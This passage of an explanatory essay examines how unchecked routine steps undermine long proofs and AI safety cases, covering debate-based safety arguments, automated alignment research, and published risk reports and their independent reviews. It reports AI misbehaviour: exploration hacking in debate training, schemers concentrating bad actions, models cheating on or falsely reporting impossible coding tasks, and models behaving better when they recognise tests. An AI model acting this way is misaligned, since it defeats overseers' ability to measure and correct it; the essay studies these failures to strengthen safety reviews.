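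The intervals account for chance, but not for a biased choice of papers or for errors that cause other errors. Two of Lamport's 11 false results followed from mistakes in other papers on his list. Without those two, the count is 9 in 26, or 35%, with an interval from 19% to 54%.

Neither sample measures the chance that a gap judged minor is fatal. 39% is probably much too high an estimate of that chance, because a reviewer who calls a gap minor has already set aside the gaps that look serious.

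### From one step to a whole argument

Suppose a reviewer accepts n routine steps without working them out. Let e be the chance that a given step is wrong, and f the share of wrong steps that are fatal. Each step is then fatally wrong with probability ef, and otherwise it is either correct or mendable. If the steps fail independently, the chance that all n escape a fatal error is (1 − ef)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one is fatally wrong is

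1 − (1 − ef)ⁿ

With e = 1%, f = 10% and n = 200, a given step is fatally wrong one time in a thousand, and the argument fails about 18% of the time. Small changes in the inputs matter a great deal:

| Error rate per step (e) | Share of errors that are fatal (f) | Steps (n) | Chance of a fatal step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 200 | 18% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 200 | 2% |
| 1% | 1% | 200 | 2% |
| 1% | 39% | 200 | 54% |
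| 1% | 10% | 20 | 2% |
| 1% | 10% | 1,000 | 63% |

A reviewer needs to know only the product ef, not e and f separately. Thirteen per cent of Bergman's papers had a false result, which gives a rough idea of the product's size. If a typical paper had 100 steps, about one step in 700 was fatal to a claim, and if it had 1,000, about one in 7,000. Nobody has counted the steps, and these figures cover hard steps as well as routine ones.

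The low individual-degree paper is the best-documented case, with 12 faults in 181 definitions and statements. That makes e about 7%, and f could be anything from 0 to 22%. For another paper of the same length and quality, the formula gives a chance of failure between 0 and 93%.

### When errors come in clusters

Steps in the same argument don't fail independently, because one author wrote them and one misunderstanding can make several of them wrong. Without independence, the chance of at least one fatal step can be as low as ef, if the steps all fail together, or as high as n × ef, if no two ever fail together. In the example above, the range is 0.1% to 20%, so the 18% figure is close to the worst case.

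Suppose 90% of arguments come from careful authors, who make a fatal error in 1 of every 10,000 steps, and 10% come from careless authors, who make one in 91 of every 10,000. The average is still 1 in 1,000, but the chance that a 200-step argument contains a fatal step falls from 18% to 10%, because the fatal steps are concentrated in fewer arguments. A reviewer who learns that an argument has a fatal step should then think it about 82% likely that the author is careless, and should distrust the other steps too.

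Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, apply similar arithmetic to safety cases. One of their examples, from Barrett and colleagues, is a promise to take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week. The developer must detect new attacks, revise the safety case and take the system offline, and the estimated confidence in these steps was 48%, 81% and 56% respectively. Multiplying these estimates gives 22% confidence that the promise will be kept. Adding the doubts (52%, 19% and 44%) gives 115%, which leaves no confidence. Adding doubts never overstates confidence, however the failures are related, but here it is too pessimistic. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that the product is exact because each estimate already assumes that the earlier stages worked.

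They no longer recommend either calculation for general use, because both give very low confidence in the top claim whatever the argument's structure. With 200 sub-claims, each 99% certain, the product is only 13%. One reason is that the calculation treats every false sub-claim as fatal, which is the same as setting f to 100%.

A calculation also needs to allow for gaps between the sub-claims and the claim above them. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (2026) describes a method by Hobbs and Lloyd that includes a number called leakage, the chance that a claim is false even if everything offered in support of it is true. In the safety case about cyberattacks, leakage would cover the possibility that there is a route to harm the case doesn't list. Setting leakage to zero assumes that the list is complete.

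### When the argument itself may be wrong

Some safety arguments end in a number, such as a one-in-a-million risk of disaster. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is the risk if the argument is sound. Write X for the disaster and A for the argument being sound. The full risk is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where P(X | A) means the probability of X given that A is true.

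Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that its argument is wrong, in which case the risk would be 5%. The possibility that the argument is wrong contributes 0.05 × 0.01, or one in 2,000, to the total risk, and the report's own estimate adds almost nothing. The total is about 500 times the published figure, and it would still be about one in 2,000 if the report had claimed one in a billion. Reducing it would require checking the argument better or finding evidence that the system is safe even if the argument fails.

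Ord and colleagues tested their reasoning on particle colliders. Some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory might create a form of matter that would convert the Earth into more of itself. A 1999 analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year, using an argument of about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of an error somewhere would be 0.3%. Most errors would be harmless, so the chance of disaster would be lower. But for the added risk to stay below two in a billion, the chance of disaster if the argument were flawed would have to be below about one in 1.5 million.

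That argument did have a gap. It relied on the survival of planets and stars that natural particles have bombarded for billions of years. In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that people will always find that their own planet has survived, however dangerous such collisions are. They repaired the gap by correcting for this, and concluded that the risk was below one in a trillion per year, which was lower than the old limit.

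Some claimed risks are far smaller than anyone's chance of making a mistake. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, co-author of a safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. At that level, the published number is almost no guide to the full risk, which depends on how reliable the argument is.

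Ord and colleagues divide the ways an argument can fail into inadequate theories, inadequate models and wrong calculations. In the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, the designers understood the theory, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7. The bomb's yield was 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Checking the arithmetic would not have revealed the omission. Gwern quotes the mathematician Richard Hamming, who was asked to check a calculation of the chance that a test bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Hamming found the arithmetic apparently correct but did not know whether the formulas were. The man who had asked him replied that he wanted the arithmetic checked, not the physics. A proof assistant can likewise check whether a conclusion follows from the formulas, but not whether the formulas describe the physics correctly.

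### Disputes about the numbers

Anyone who uses the formula has to choose a probability that the argument is wrong. Ord and colleagues start from the retraction rate in a large database of biomedical papers, which was about 6 in 100,000. A statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 0.1% and 1% if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Lamport's count would put the probability at about a third. In the one-in-a-million example, the raw retraction rate gives a full risk of about one in 240,000, and Lamport's rate gives one in 60. A safety case that a hostile team has examined for months is unlike either group of papers, so neither rate can simply be applied to it.

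The risk if the argument is wrong is even harder to estimate. A flaw removes a reason to believe that a system is safe but isn't evidence of danger, so the right figure is the risk that someone would estimate without the argument. That risk was low for Adam, because its users could see it working, but high for OCB2, because an attacker could choose the input that the proof had overlooked.

For the LHC, Ord and colleagues started from a limit on expected deaths. If the world accepted at most 1,000, the risk of killing all 6.5 billion people then alive would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the safety argument had only a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it overly bold to assume this without a separate argument. Physicists could answer that they had such arguments, one of which is discussed below.

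Errors can make most estimates too high as well as too low, but when a risk estimate is already close to zero, the true risk can't be much lower. One objection to the formula is that it would rule out every action, since nobody can prove that even dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that not dropping it seems just as likely to do so. Their reply is reasonable, but it depends on judging whether there is a plausible way for harm to occur, and the formula can't supply that judgement.

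They also apply the method to their own paper. Suppose a report claims a risk of one in a billion and their method raises it to one in a million. Even if there is a 90% chance that their method is wrong, the weighted average of the two estimates is about one in 10 million, which is 100 times the report's figure.

Some critics object to putting any number on confidence, because the number looks more precise than it is. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, where managers relied on numerical risk estimates although engineers had serious worries about seals in cold weather. But words can mislead too, as when officials understood "fair chance" in different ways before the Bay of Pigs invasion. Bloomfield and Rushby use numbers only after reviewers have examined the logic and looked for defeaters. A good use of the formula is to find which input would change the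 decision and then investigate it.

### Is the claim true anyway?

The probability that a claim is true after its proof fails depends heavily on how plausible the claim was to begin with. Suppose 90% of the claims that mathematicians try to prove are true. Suppose also that they publish flawed proofs for 20% of the true claims and 50% of the false ones, for which any proof must be flawed. Out of 100 claims, 18 true ones and 5 false ones would have flawed proofs, so 78% of the claims with flawed proofs would be true. If only half of all the claims were true, the figure would be 29%.

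Gwern suggests that mathematicians develop a sense for which statements are true, perhaps by trying many examples or half-consciously exploring possible proofs. He quotes Rota's report that Solomon Lefschetz was known for always guessing right, although every proof he gave had something wrong with it. Good guessers choose claims that are true for reasons missing from their proofs.

Two famous guesses failed in 2026. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) explains that he found grids with slightly more than n such pairs and conjectured that no arrangement does much better. His conjecture was that, for any fixed ε above 0, the number of pairs stays below n¹⁺ᵋ once n is large enough. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its models had disproved this by finding arrangements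 that exceed this limit for some fixed ε.

*An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* (Senger, 2026) reports that Sawin then raised the number of pairs to a constant times n to the power 1.014114. Leaving aside the constant, the extra factor of n to the power 0.014114 reaches 2 only when n is about 2 × 10²¹, so testing small arrangements would not have given mathematicians much reason to doubt Erdős.

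The Jacobian conjecture is about maps that move each point to a new position given by polynomials in its coordinates. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks space near a point, and is negative if the map also flips space over. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample in July, which Roytburg (2026) describes in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*. Its determinant is −2 everywhere, but it sends three different points to the same place, so no map can undo it. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, credit the AI system Claude Fable with work that led to the map, and verified the counterexample in Isabelle.

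The Jacobian conjecture had attracted faulty proofs for decades. According to an account that Gwern quotes, one mathematician published three of them, and three to five more appeared on arXiv each year. But that account concerns the two-variable case, and the counterexample needs three variables, so the statement they tried to prove may still be true.

Two refutations don't show that mathematicians guess badly, just as famous failures don't show that proofs usually fail. Some other old conjectures turned out to be right in the same year as the refutations. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a formal version of a new proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, which is about covering every link in a network exactly twice with closed loops. Conjectures that stay open for 80 years are also unrepresentative, because mathematicians soon prove many of the easy true ones.

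A developer makes a safety argument because it wants to deploy a system, whether or not experts had independently expected the system to be safe. So if the argument fails, the mathematicians' record is no reason to think the safety claim is probably true anyway.

### How much a second argument adds

An author can guard against a fatal gap by giving a separate argument for the same claim, known as an argument leg. Gwern mentions that Isaac Newton solved a probability problem in two ways, with a list of cases and a more abstract proof. The abstract proof was wrong, and readers missed the error for more than 250 years, but the list of cases was correct and gave the right answer.

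If one leg leaves 5% doubt and another 10%, and their failures are independent, both fail only 0.5% of the time. Bloomfield and Rushby give this example and then suppose that a reviewer is only 90% sure the legs are independent. They multiply 99.5% by 90% and get 89.5%, which is lower than the 95% from the better leg alone. That seems too harsh, because the reviewer still has the better leg even if the two overlap completely. Averaging the two cases with weights of 90% and 10% gives about 99%.

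In practice, the assumptions behind the legs matter most. Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, consider two legs based on statistical tests. Each leaves 10% doubt if its assumptions hold, and its assumptions have a 10% chance of being false, in which case it gives no support. A single leg then leaves 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.1 = 19% doubt, so confidence is 81%. If two sound legs are cautiously counted as no better than one, the doubt with both is

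a(1 − r) + r

where a is the 10% doubt from the tests and r is the chance that the assumptions of both legs are false.

| Chance that both sets of assumptions are false (r) | Confidence from two legs |
|---|---|
| 10% (they always fail together) | 81% |
| 5% | 85.5% |
| 1% (the figure for independence) | 89.1% |
| 0 (they never fail together) | 90% |

Bloomfield and Littlewood doubt that independence between an argument's two legs is realistic. Discovering that one leg's assumptions are false is a reason to think that the developers don't understand the system, and so to doubt the other leg as well.

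Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, built a more detailed model of a claim that a safety system fails less than once in 1,000 demands. One leg of the argument is a long test without failures, which relies on an oracle, the means of telling right outputs from wrong ones. The other is a proof that the software meets its specification. In one of their examples, each leg alone leaves 12% doubt and the two together leave 4.5%, more than the 1.4% obtained by multiplying the doubts.

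Their model also shows how much a shared misunderstanding can increase doubt. In another example, the assessor is 80% sure that the specification is correct. The remaining doubt is 0.022% if the oracle is always right when the specification is wrong, but 9.8%, more than 400 times as much, if the oracle is always wrong in those cases.

Favorable evidence from a second leg can even reduce confidence. In one example, 10,006 tests without a failure bring confidence to 99.96%, and a successful proof then lowers it to 96.7%. The assessor in this example thinks software is very unlikely to be perfect. In the model, a proof against a wrong specification always succeeds, so a successful proof is roughly a hundred times more likely when the specification is wrong. Littlewood and Wright acknowledge that some of these numbers may be unrealistic. Still, a reviewer should ask whether a proof would have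 succeeded even if the specification were wrong.

Legs can share assumptions even when separate teams build them. *Beyond the Library* reports two formal versions of the unit distance disproof, one of 14,831 lines of Lean and the other of about 33,000. Both assume the same two earlier results without proving them in Lean. Having two versions therefore protects well against a slip in the new argument, but gives no protection against a mistake in either earlier result.

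Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano designed their 2008 analysis of the LHC with this problem in mind. Their first argument is that any tiny black holes would quickly evaporate. Their second is that black holes that didn't evaporate would also keep their electric charge, and natural particle collisions would already have shown whether such black holes were harmless. In case both arguments are wrong, Giddings and Mangano also calculate how fast a stable, neutral black hole would grow. Either it would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume the planet, or black holes from natural collisions would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Each part is meant to work when the earlier ones fail, so their assumptions overlap less than those of two similar arguments.

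### Shared weaknesses in AI alignment methods

Developers who combine several methods of making AI safe face the same problem. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten layers of protection that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten layers fail together once in 10 billion cases. If the layers always fail together, they fail 10% of the time, and nine of them add no protection.

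Even a rare common cause of failure would remove most of the benefit of backup layers. If there is a 1% chance of a condition that defeats every layer, the chance that all of them fail is at least 1%, however many the developer adds and even if they otherwise fail independently. Failures that tend to occur together make it more likely that all the backups fail, although they make a chain of steps that must all be right more likely to hold.

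Dung and Mai compared seven alignment methods against seven conditions that might make them fail. Three of the cheapest methods train a model on human ratings, on ratings by another AI system, or on answers from a weaker supervisor. They judged that five of the conditions could make all three fail, including an AI system that pretends to be aligned early in training, and tasks where judging an answer is about as hard as producing it. A developer that used all three would therefore have far less protection than three methods that failed independently would provide.

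Debate and representation engineering, which changes a model's internal activity directly, seem to complement each other better. Only one of the seven conditions clearly defeats both, which is that a model behaves well in training but generalises dangerously to new situations. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and some entries in their table are doubtful. They list iterated amplification, in which people break hard tasks into easier ones for AI systems, as safe from deception and collusion, but write in the text that it may be prone to both. Nobody has yet measured how often these methods fail together.

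## Which steps in AI safety cases are treated as routine?

Debate is a training method in which two AI systems argue opposing sides of a question before a judge, and the winner earns a reward. The hope is that a judge who couldn't answer the question alone can still tell which side has the better argument. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show to argue that a system trained this way is safe. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues wrote it at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. They say that current techniques don't make the argument strong, but they spell out its steps in unusual detail, which makes it possible to see where a reviewer might stop checking too early.

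### A safety case built on debate

The case concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by faking data. The agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection. Developers send in a question, and the agent works for perhaps 12 hours on something that would take people one or two weeks, then sends back a paper. The developers then reset the datacentre.

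The argument that this is safe has four links:

1. Training has taught the system to play the debate game well.
2. A system that plays well gives correct answers, apart from a small fraction of mistakes.
3. That fraction stays small after deployment, because training continues.
4. The setting can tolerate that many mistakes.

"Playing well" means both debaters are close to a global equilibrium, where neither could win much more often by switching to any other strategy. In a local equilibrium, neither can gain from the small changes tried during training, but a very different strategy might still do better.

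The second link compares a real debate with an exhaustive one that would be too large to run, in which the debaters follow up every possible argument and a judge rules on every branch. Buhl and colleagues assume that the exhaustive debate would give true answers and that a short debate between good players would give nearly the same ones.

| Link | Needs a proof | Assumption | Needs observation |
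|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The system plays well | Good players with realistic computing power exist | The main danger is a system that avoids certain strategies in training | Results have levelled off, and neither player is holding back |
| 2. Good play means correct answers | A short debate nearly matches an exhaustive one | Small changes in probabilities don't change the answer | Judges have few systematic biases |
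| 3. Answers stay correct | Continued training limits the harm from errors | Updates come often enough | Developers have set up the training properly |
| 4. The setting tolerates errors | Too many bad actions in one run are unlikely | Runs can't coordinate, and the list of threats is complete | How many bad actions sabotage would take |

Most of the proofs don't exist yet. Earlier researchers proved that debaters with unlimited computing power who play perfectly can settle a very large class of questions before a judge with limited time, but real systems are limited in both respects. A fast method exists for finding equilibria in games small enough to write out as a table, but debate is too large for that.

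The experimental evidence was also limited when Buhl and colleagues wrote. Debate had made judges more accurate in tests where the debaters had information the judge lacked, but not in tests where that advantage was small or absent.

### Obfuscated arguments and stability

In a basic form of debate, Alice defends an answer by breaking it into smaller claims. Bob picks one to dispute, and they repeat this until a claim is simple enough for the judge to check. Bob loses if he can't find a flaw.

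An obfuscated argument contains a flaw that neither debater can locate. Suppose Alice claims that 91 is prime. Bob can tell that she is wrong without finding a factor, because 2ᵖ⁻¹ leaves remainder 1 when divided by any odd prime p, but 2⁹⁰ leaves remainder 64 when divided by 91. Alice answers that no number from 2 to 5 divides 91, and neither does any number from 6 to 9, which together would prove her claim. One of these statements must be false, and because the numbers are small, Bob soon finds that 7 divides 91.

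The same test can quickly show that a 600-digit number is not prime, but finding a factor may be far too hard for either debater. Alice can keep cutting the range of possible factors in half. Bob has to guess which half contains a factor, and a single wrong guess leaves him disputing a true statement. He would need about 1,000 correct guesses in a row, so he loses even though he knows that Alice's claim is false.

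Buhl and colleagues hope to rely on a newer version called prover-estimator debate, in which Bob gives every smaller claim a probability instead of choosing one to attack. If Alice offers 1,000 claims and Bob knows that one is false but not which, he can rate each at 99.9% without having to find the false one. Alice can't find it either, so she can't show that any particular rating is too low.

This creates a new difficulty, because a small change in the ratings can greatly change the probability of the conclusion. If Alice's conclusion needs all 1,000 claims and their errors are independent, ratings of 100% make the conclusion certain, while ratings of 99.9% make it only 37% likely. The method therefore needs a stability assumption, that small changes in the probabilities don't change the overall answer. A conclusion that needs any 600 of the 1,000 claims would easily satisfy this assumption.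 A long proof usually needs every step, so the assumption looks weakest for the arguments that most resemble mathematics. Buhl and colleagues didn't know how to support it and left the space for evidence blank.

They see instability as mainly a threat to usefulness, because when a question is unstable, prover-estimator debate gives no answer rather than a false one. But developers would also use debate to judge whether the agent's next action is right, and they would have to decide what happens when that debate gives no answer. If the agent may go ahead anyway, the safety argument doesn't cover that action.

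### A true theorem and a dishonest system

A theorem about good players says nothing about a system that has not learned to play well. A made-up game shows how far apart the two can be. The table gives Alice's chance of winning a debate:

| | Bob gives an ordinary reply | Bob gives the best rebuttal |
|---|---|---|
| Alice answers truthfully | 60% | 60% |
| Alice answers falsely | 80% | 10% |

Alice is truthful in every equilibrium of this game. If she sometimes answered falsely, Bob would do better by always using the rebuttal, and then she would do better by telling the truth. Even with imperfect play, as long as neither player could gain more than one percentage point by changing strategy, Alice answers falsely at most 4% of the time.

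But suppose Bob never tries the rebuttal during training. Alice learns that false answers win 80% of the time and settles on lying every time, which doesn't contradict the theorem. Bob keeps losing, and none of the replies he tries helps, so both players' results level off. Buhl and colleagues would use this levelling off as part of their evidence that training has converged.

Bob might miss the rebuttal because it is hard to find. He might also avoid it on purpose so that training doesn't reinforce finding it, which researchers call exploration hacking. The same system plays both sides in training, so it could argue Bob's side badly in order to keep giving false answers.

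Buhl and colleagues suggest freezing Alice and training Bob further. If Bob then found the rebuttal, Alice's success rate in the example would drop from 80% to 10%, and the developer would know that something had been wrong. If Bob kept avoiding it, the rate would stay at 80% and the developer would be falsely reassured. Buhl and colleagues list several other ideas, but say that nobody yet knows how to get a reliable guarantee and that this is a major gap in their case.

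### The steps that look finished

Reviewers can hardly overlook a blank space left for evidence. They are more likely to overlook steps that Buhl and colleagues call straightforward, or that look like bookkeeping.

The third link is one of them. If training continues during deployment, the system stays under the same pressure to be correct, so the developer seems to need only the right settings. The printed text mistakenly asks for the latency of the updates to be "high enough", when the argument needs frequent updates and therefore low latency, but any engineer would read it correctly. More seriously, continued training may also make the agent more capable, so that it needs fewer bad actions to sabotage the research. Buhl and colleagues list this as a defeater of the fourth link. As with Kempe's two colour swaps, the third and fourth links can each look sound alone, even though the third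 disturbs what the fourth relies on.

The fourth link ends with a calculation of the expected number of bad actions, which they again call straightforward. Suppose that a run involves 10,000 actions, 0.1% of actions are bad, and sabotage takes 30 bad actions. The expected number is then 10, and if errors occur independently, the chance of 30 or more in a run is about one in four million. But the average would also be 10 if two-thirds of runs contained no bad actions and the rest contained 30, in which case a third of runs would be sabotaged. The average error rate can't distinguish these cases, and a system that was scheming, meaning covertly pursuing a hidden goal, would have a reason to concentrate its bad actions.

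A word's meaning can also change between claims. One part of a debate might use "safe" to mean that a model refuses dangerous requests, while another uses it to mean that the model has no hidden goals. A judge who sees only one claim at a time could correctly accept both, even though the conclusion drawn from them doesn't follow. Some forms of debate let one debater cross-examine the other about such inconsistencies, but prover-estimator debate does not.

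Finally, the fourth link depends on a list of threats: false research papers, malicious code hidden in what leaves the datacentre, and the agent's escape. The evidence that this list is complete comes from threat modelling with expert advice. The cyberattack example relied on the same kind of completeness claim in the word "only".

### Errors in automated alignment research

AI companies hope to have AI agents do much of the research on alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Under one plan, agents help assess whether the next model is scheming, and if the assessment is favourable, that model joins them in assessing its successor.

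*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automating alignment research with AI agents could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment, even if no agent is scheming. The researchers reason that alignment work involves many judgements that people make poorly and can't easily check, such as how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a larger one. Three of the four researchers also worked on the debate case.

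Training on human approval selects for the errors that people miss. Suppose an agent's early work contains 100 obvious errors, of which reviewers catch 95%, and 10 subtle ones, of which they catch 10%. They find 96 errors and miss 14. Training penalises the errors that reviewers catch, so later work might contain 2 obvious errors and 9 subtle ones. Reviewers would then find about 3 errors, a fall of 97%, and miss about 8, a fall of less than half. Anyone who judged the agent by the errors found would greatly overestimate its improvement.

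Agents also make mistakes that no human colleague would make. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names a file `scheming_test.py`, so the model under test can work out what the test is for. The mistake is easy to fix, but a reviewer may never think to look for it. More capable agents might eventually use arguments that people can't follow.

Evidence can mislead even when each piece of research is careful. If ten papers all indicate that a model isn't scheming but depend on the same theory of how models behave, they deserve much less weight than ten independent results. Such dependence can be hard to spot. Suppose either exactly one of three papers is wrong or all three are, and these four possibilities are equally likely. Each paper is then wrong half the time, and any two look independent. But all three are wrong a quarter of the time, twice as often as they would be if they were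 independent.

One reply is that human researchers also make errors that nobody notices at first, and science has progressed anyway because later work exposes them. Bowkis and colleagues accept this for most fields, but argue that in alignment a mistaken assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake. How much this matters depends on the setting. The sealed datacentre in the debate case is meant to let early systems do useful research where a few errors can't do much damage.

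Supporters of automation also hope that skills will carry over from tasks that people can check to tasks that they can't. Bowkis and colleagues attribute a version of this view to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, citing an interview. Models already write well, for example, although good writing is hard to define. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people can reliably recognise good writing, so models' success at it is a poor guide to tasks on which human judgement is unreliable.

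Debate might help by breaking a hard judgement into easier ones. But the debate methods developed so far rely on the smaller claims combining like steps in a proof, and a real safety assessment has to combine uncertain, overlapping evidence. An agent could instead pick out a few key papers for people to examine closely, but then the whole assessment would depend on the agent's choice.

The argument is plausible, but nobody has measured its central quantity, which is how many errors survive review in AI research compared with human research. Bowkis and colleagues take their figures from errors that someone caught, and they acknowledge that many current errors are fairly easy to catch. They report, for example, that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and that GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such tasks in 29% of samples. One of their proposals, to hide errors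 in a collection of research papers and see which ones AI-assisted reviewers miss, would supply better evidence.

### Anthropic's risk report and METR's reviews

The debate case is hypothetical, but companies already publish arguments about the safety of real models. The blog post *making sense of the misalignment risk model* describes a 186-page report that Anthropic released in August 2026. The report covers misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers didn't intend), automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. According to the post, the misalignment part is the most formal.

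Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides the misalignment argument into eight claims. The seventh, "Threat modeling is sufficient", serves the same purpose as the list of threats in the debate case. It gets about two pages, compared with about twelve for the claim that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. That may be enough, but the other claims cover only threats that someone thought of.

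That twelve-page claim relies partly on experience with earlier Anthropic models. This experience is reasonable evidence, though relying on it somewhat resembles the belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after 30 years of flying. Anthropic lists as one limitation of its argument that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

In October, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a review of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were good enough. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods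 would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

So the conclusion held mostly because of what Barrett and colleagues would call an inability argument. Such an argument weakens as models improve, and a reviewer who applied the favourable verdict to the next model would be relying on the parts that METR found inadequate. Even for the models in question, an obvious defeater is that they may have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes, a possibility Anthropic itself lists.

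The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their effort as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but made no redactions.

METR's reviews of the section on automated research show the same split between argument and conclusion. In METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February edition, the reviewers did not think Anthropic had adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. For the review of the August edition (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive non-public data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but disagreed with Anthropic about the company's early-warning threshold, because it thought it plausible that the models had already crossed it.

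### OpenAI's safety cases

More recently, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards. It called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because models develop new and complex behaviour as they become more capable.

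In November, OpenAI made safety cases part of its own process. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* describes reviews before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. The company combines alignment training, sealed test environments, monitoring and blocking safeguards, and calls this defence in depth. A reviewer could easily assume without checking that these layers fail independently.

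Ajeya Cotra, who works on METR's investigations but was writing for herself, thinks it is premature to talk of verifying safety cases. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she writes that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too general and imprecise for anyone to confirm or refute cleanly, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. She would rather see outside investigators produce and publish much more evidence, so that other scientists can judge it.

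Her objection matters for finding gaps. Liouville could question Lamé's proof within minutes because Lamé had stated a definite step. If a company says only that its monitoring is strong, a reviewer has no specific step to question. Structure still helps once there is evidence, because it shows which conclusion each result is supposed to support.

### The critique from safety engineering

The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, the safety engineers Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that AI researchers have borrowed the name and prestige of safety cases but left out much of the method.

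Their main objection is that AI researchers have mostly written safety cases for the moment of deployment, whereas engineers in other fields start a safety case when they begin designing a system and revise it until they retire the system. Often the AI safety case amounts to little more than the claim that the developer tested a finished model and found nothing wrong. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and tests, such as those for bird strikes, are only one part of the argument for its safety.

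Feakins and colleagues also criticise a template for cyberattack safety cases that goes from evidence to the claim that an AI system poses no risk of new kinds of attack, with no argument in between. The template omits the reasons for thinking that the tests cover the attacks that matter, so the reader has to supply them. If the developer never worked them out either, the gap is what Fallis calls untraversed.

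They recommend that developers begin by searching systematically for hazards, record each one in a log, and eliminate it or reduce its likelihood and severity. Someone must then take responsibility for accepting the remaining risk. Without this work, a safety case can become "paper safety", a document that merely confirms a decision already made.

The critique applies to some safety cases more than others. Buhl and colleagues build their case around training, and OpenAI's September guidelines cover training runs, so both address safety before the model is finished. Following established practice does not guarantee a sound safety case, as the Nimrod's showed.

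AI also makes the remaining risk hard to estimate. Feakins and colleagues give the example of a training method that OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, presented as cutting the risk of scheming from over 10% to under 1%. They suggest that the developer might accept the rest as residual risk. But tests can understate that risk if the model recognises them and behaves better as a result. If a model misbehaves in 5% of the situations it takes to be real, never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and recognises 90% of tests, its measured rate will be 0.5%. A developer who entered that figure in a hazard log would understate the risk tenfold.

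## How should reviewers handle steps that look routine?

Reviewers don't have time to check every step of a long argument, so they need ways to find the routine-looking steps that deserve a closer look. Some practices show where a reason is missing, and others involve trying to prove a step false. They differ greatly in how much effort they take, and few are supported by strong evidence.

### Lamport's structured proofs

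Lamport, who counted the errors in Bergman's reviews, writes proofs as numbered outlines in which every step comes with its own reason. The example in Lamport's *How to Write a 21st Century Proof* (2011) comes from a calculus textbook by Michael Spivak. The claim is that a function f is increasing on an interval if its derivative f′ is positive throughout it. Spivak's proof goes roughly like this:

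*Take two points of the interval, a < b. Then f′(x) = (f(b) − f(a))/(b − a) for some x between them. Since f′(x) > 0 and b − a > 0, it follows that f(b) > f(a).*

A structured version, slightly simplified, is as follows:

1. It is enough to assume that a < b are points of the interval and prove f(b) > f(a). *Reason: the definition of "increasing".*
2. For some x between a and b, f′(x) = (f(b) − f(a))/(b − a).
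   - 2.1. f has a derivative everywhere from a to b. *Reason: the claim assumes this for the whole interval.*
   - 2.2. f is continuous from a to b. *Reason: 2.1, and an earlier theorem that a function with a derivative is continuous.*
   - 2.3. Step 2 follows. *Reason: 2.1, 2.2 and the mean value theorem.*
3. f′(x) > 0. *Reason: the claim assumes it.*
4. f(b) > f(a), which proves the claim. *Reason: 2, 3 and b − a > 0.*

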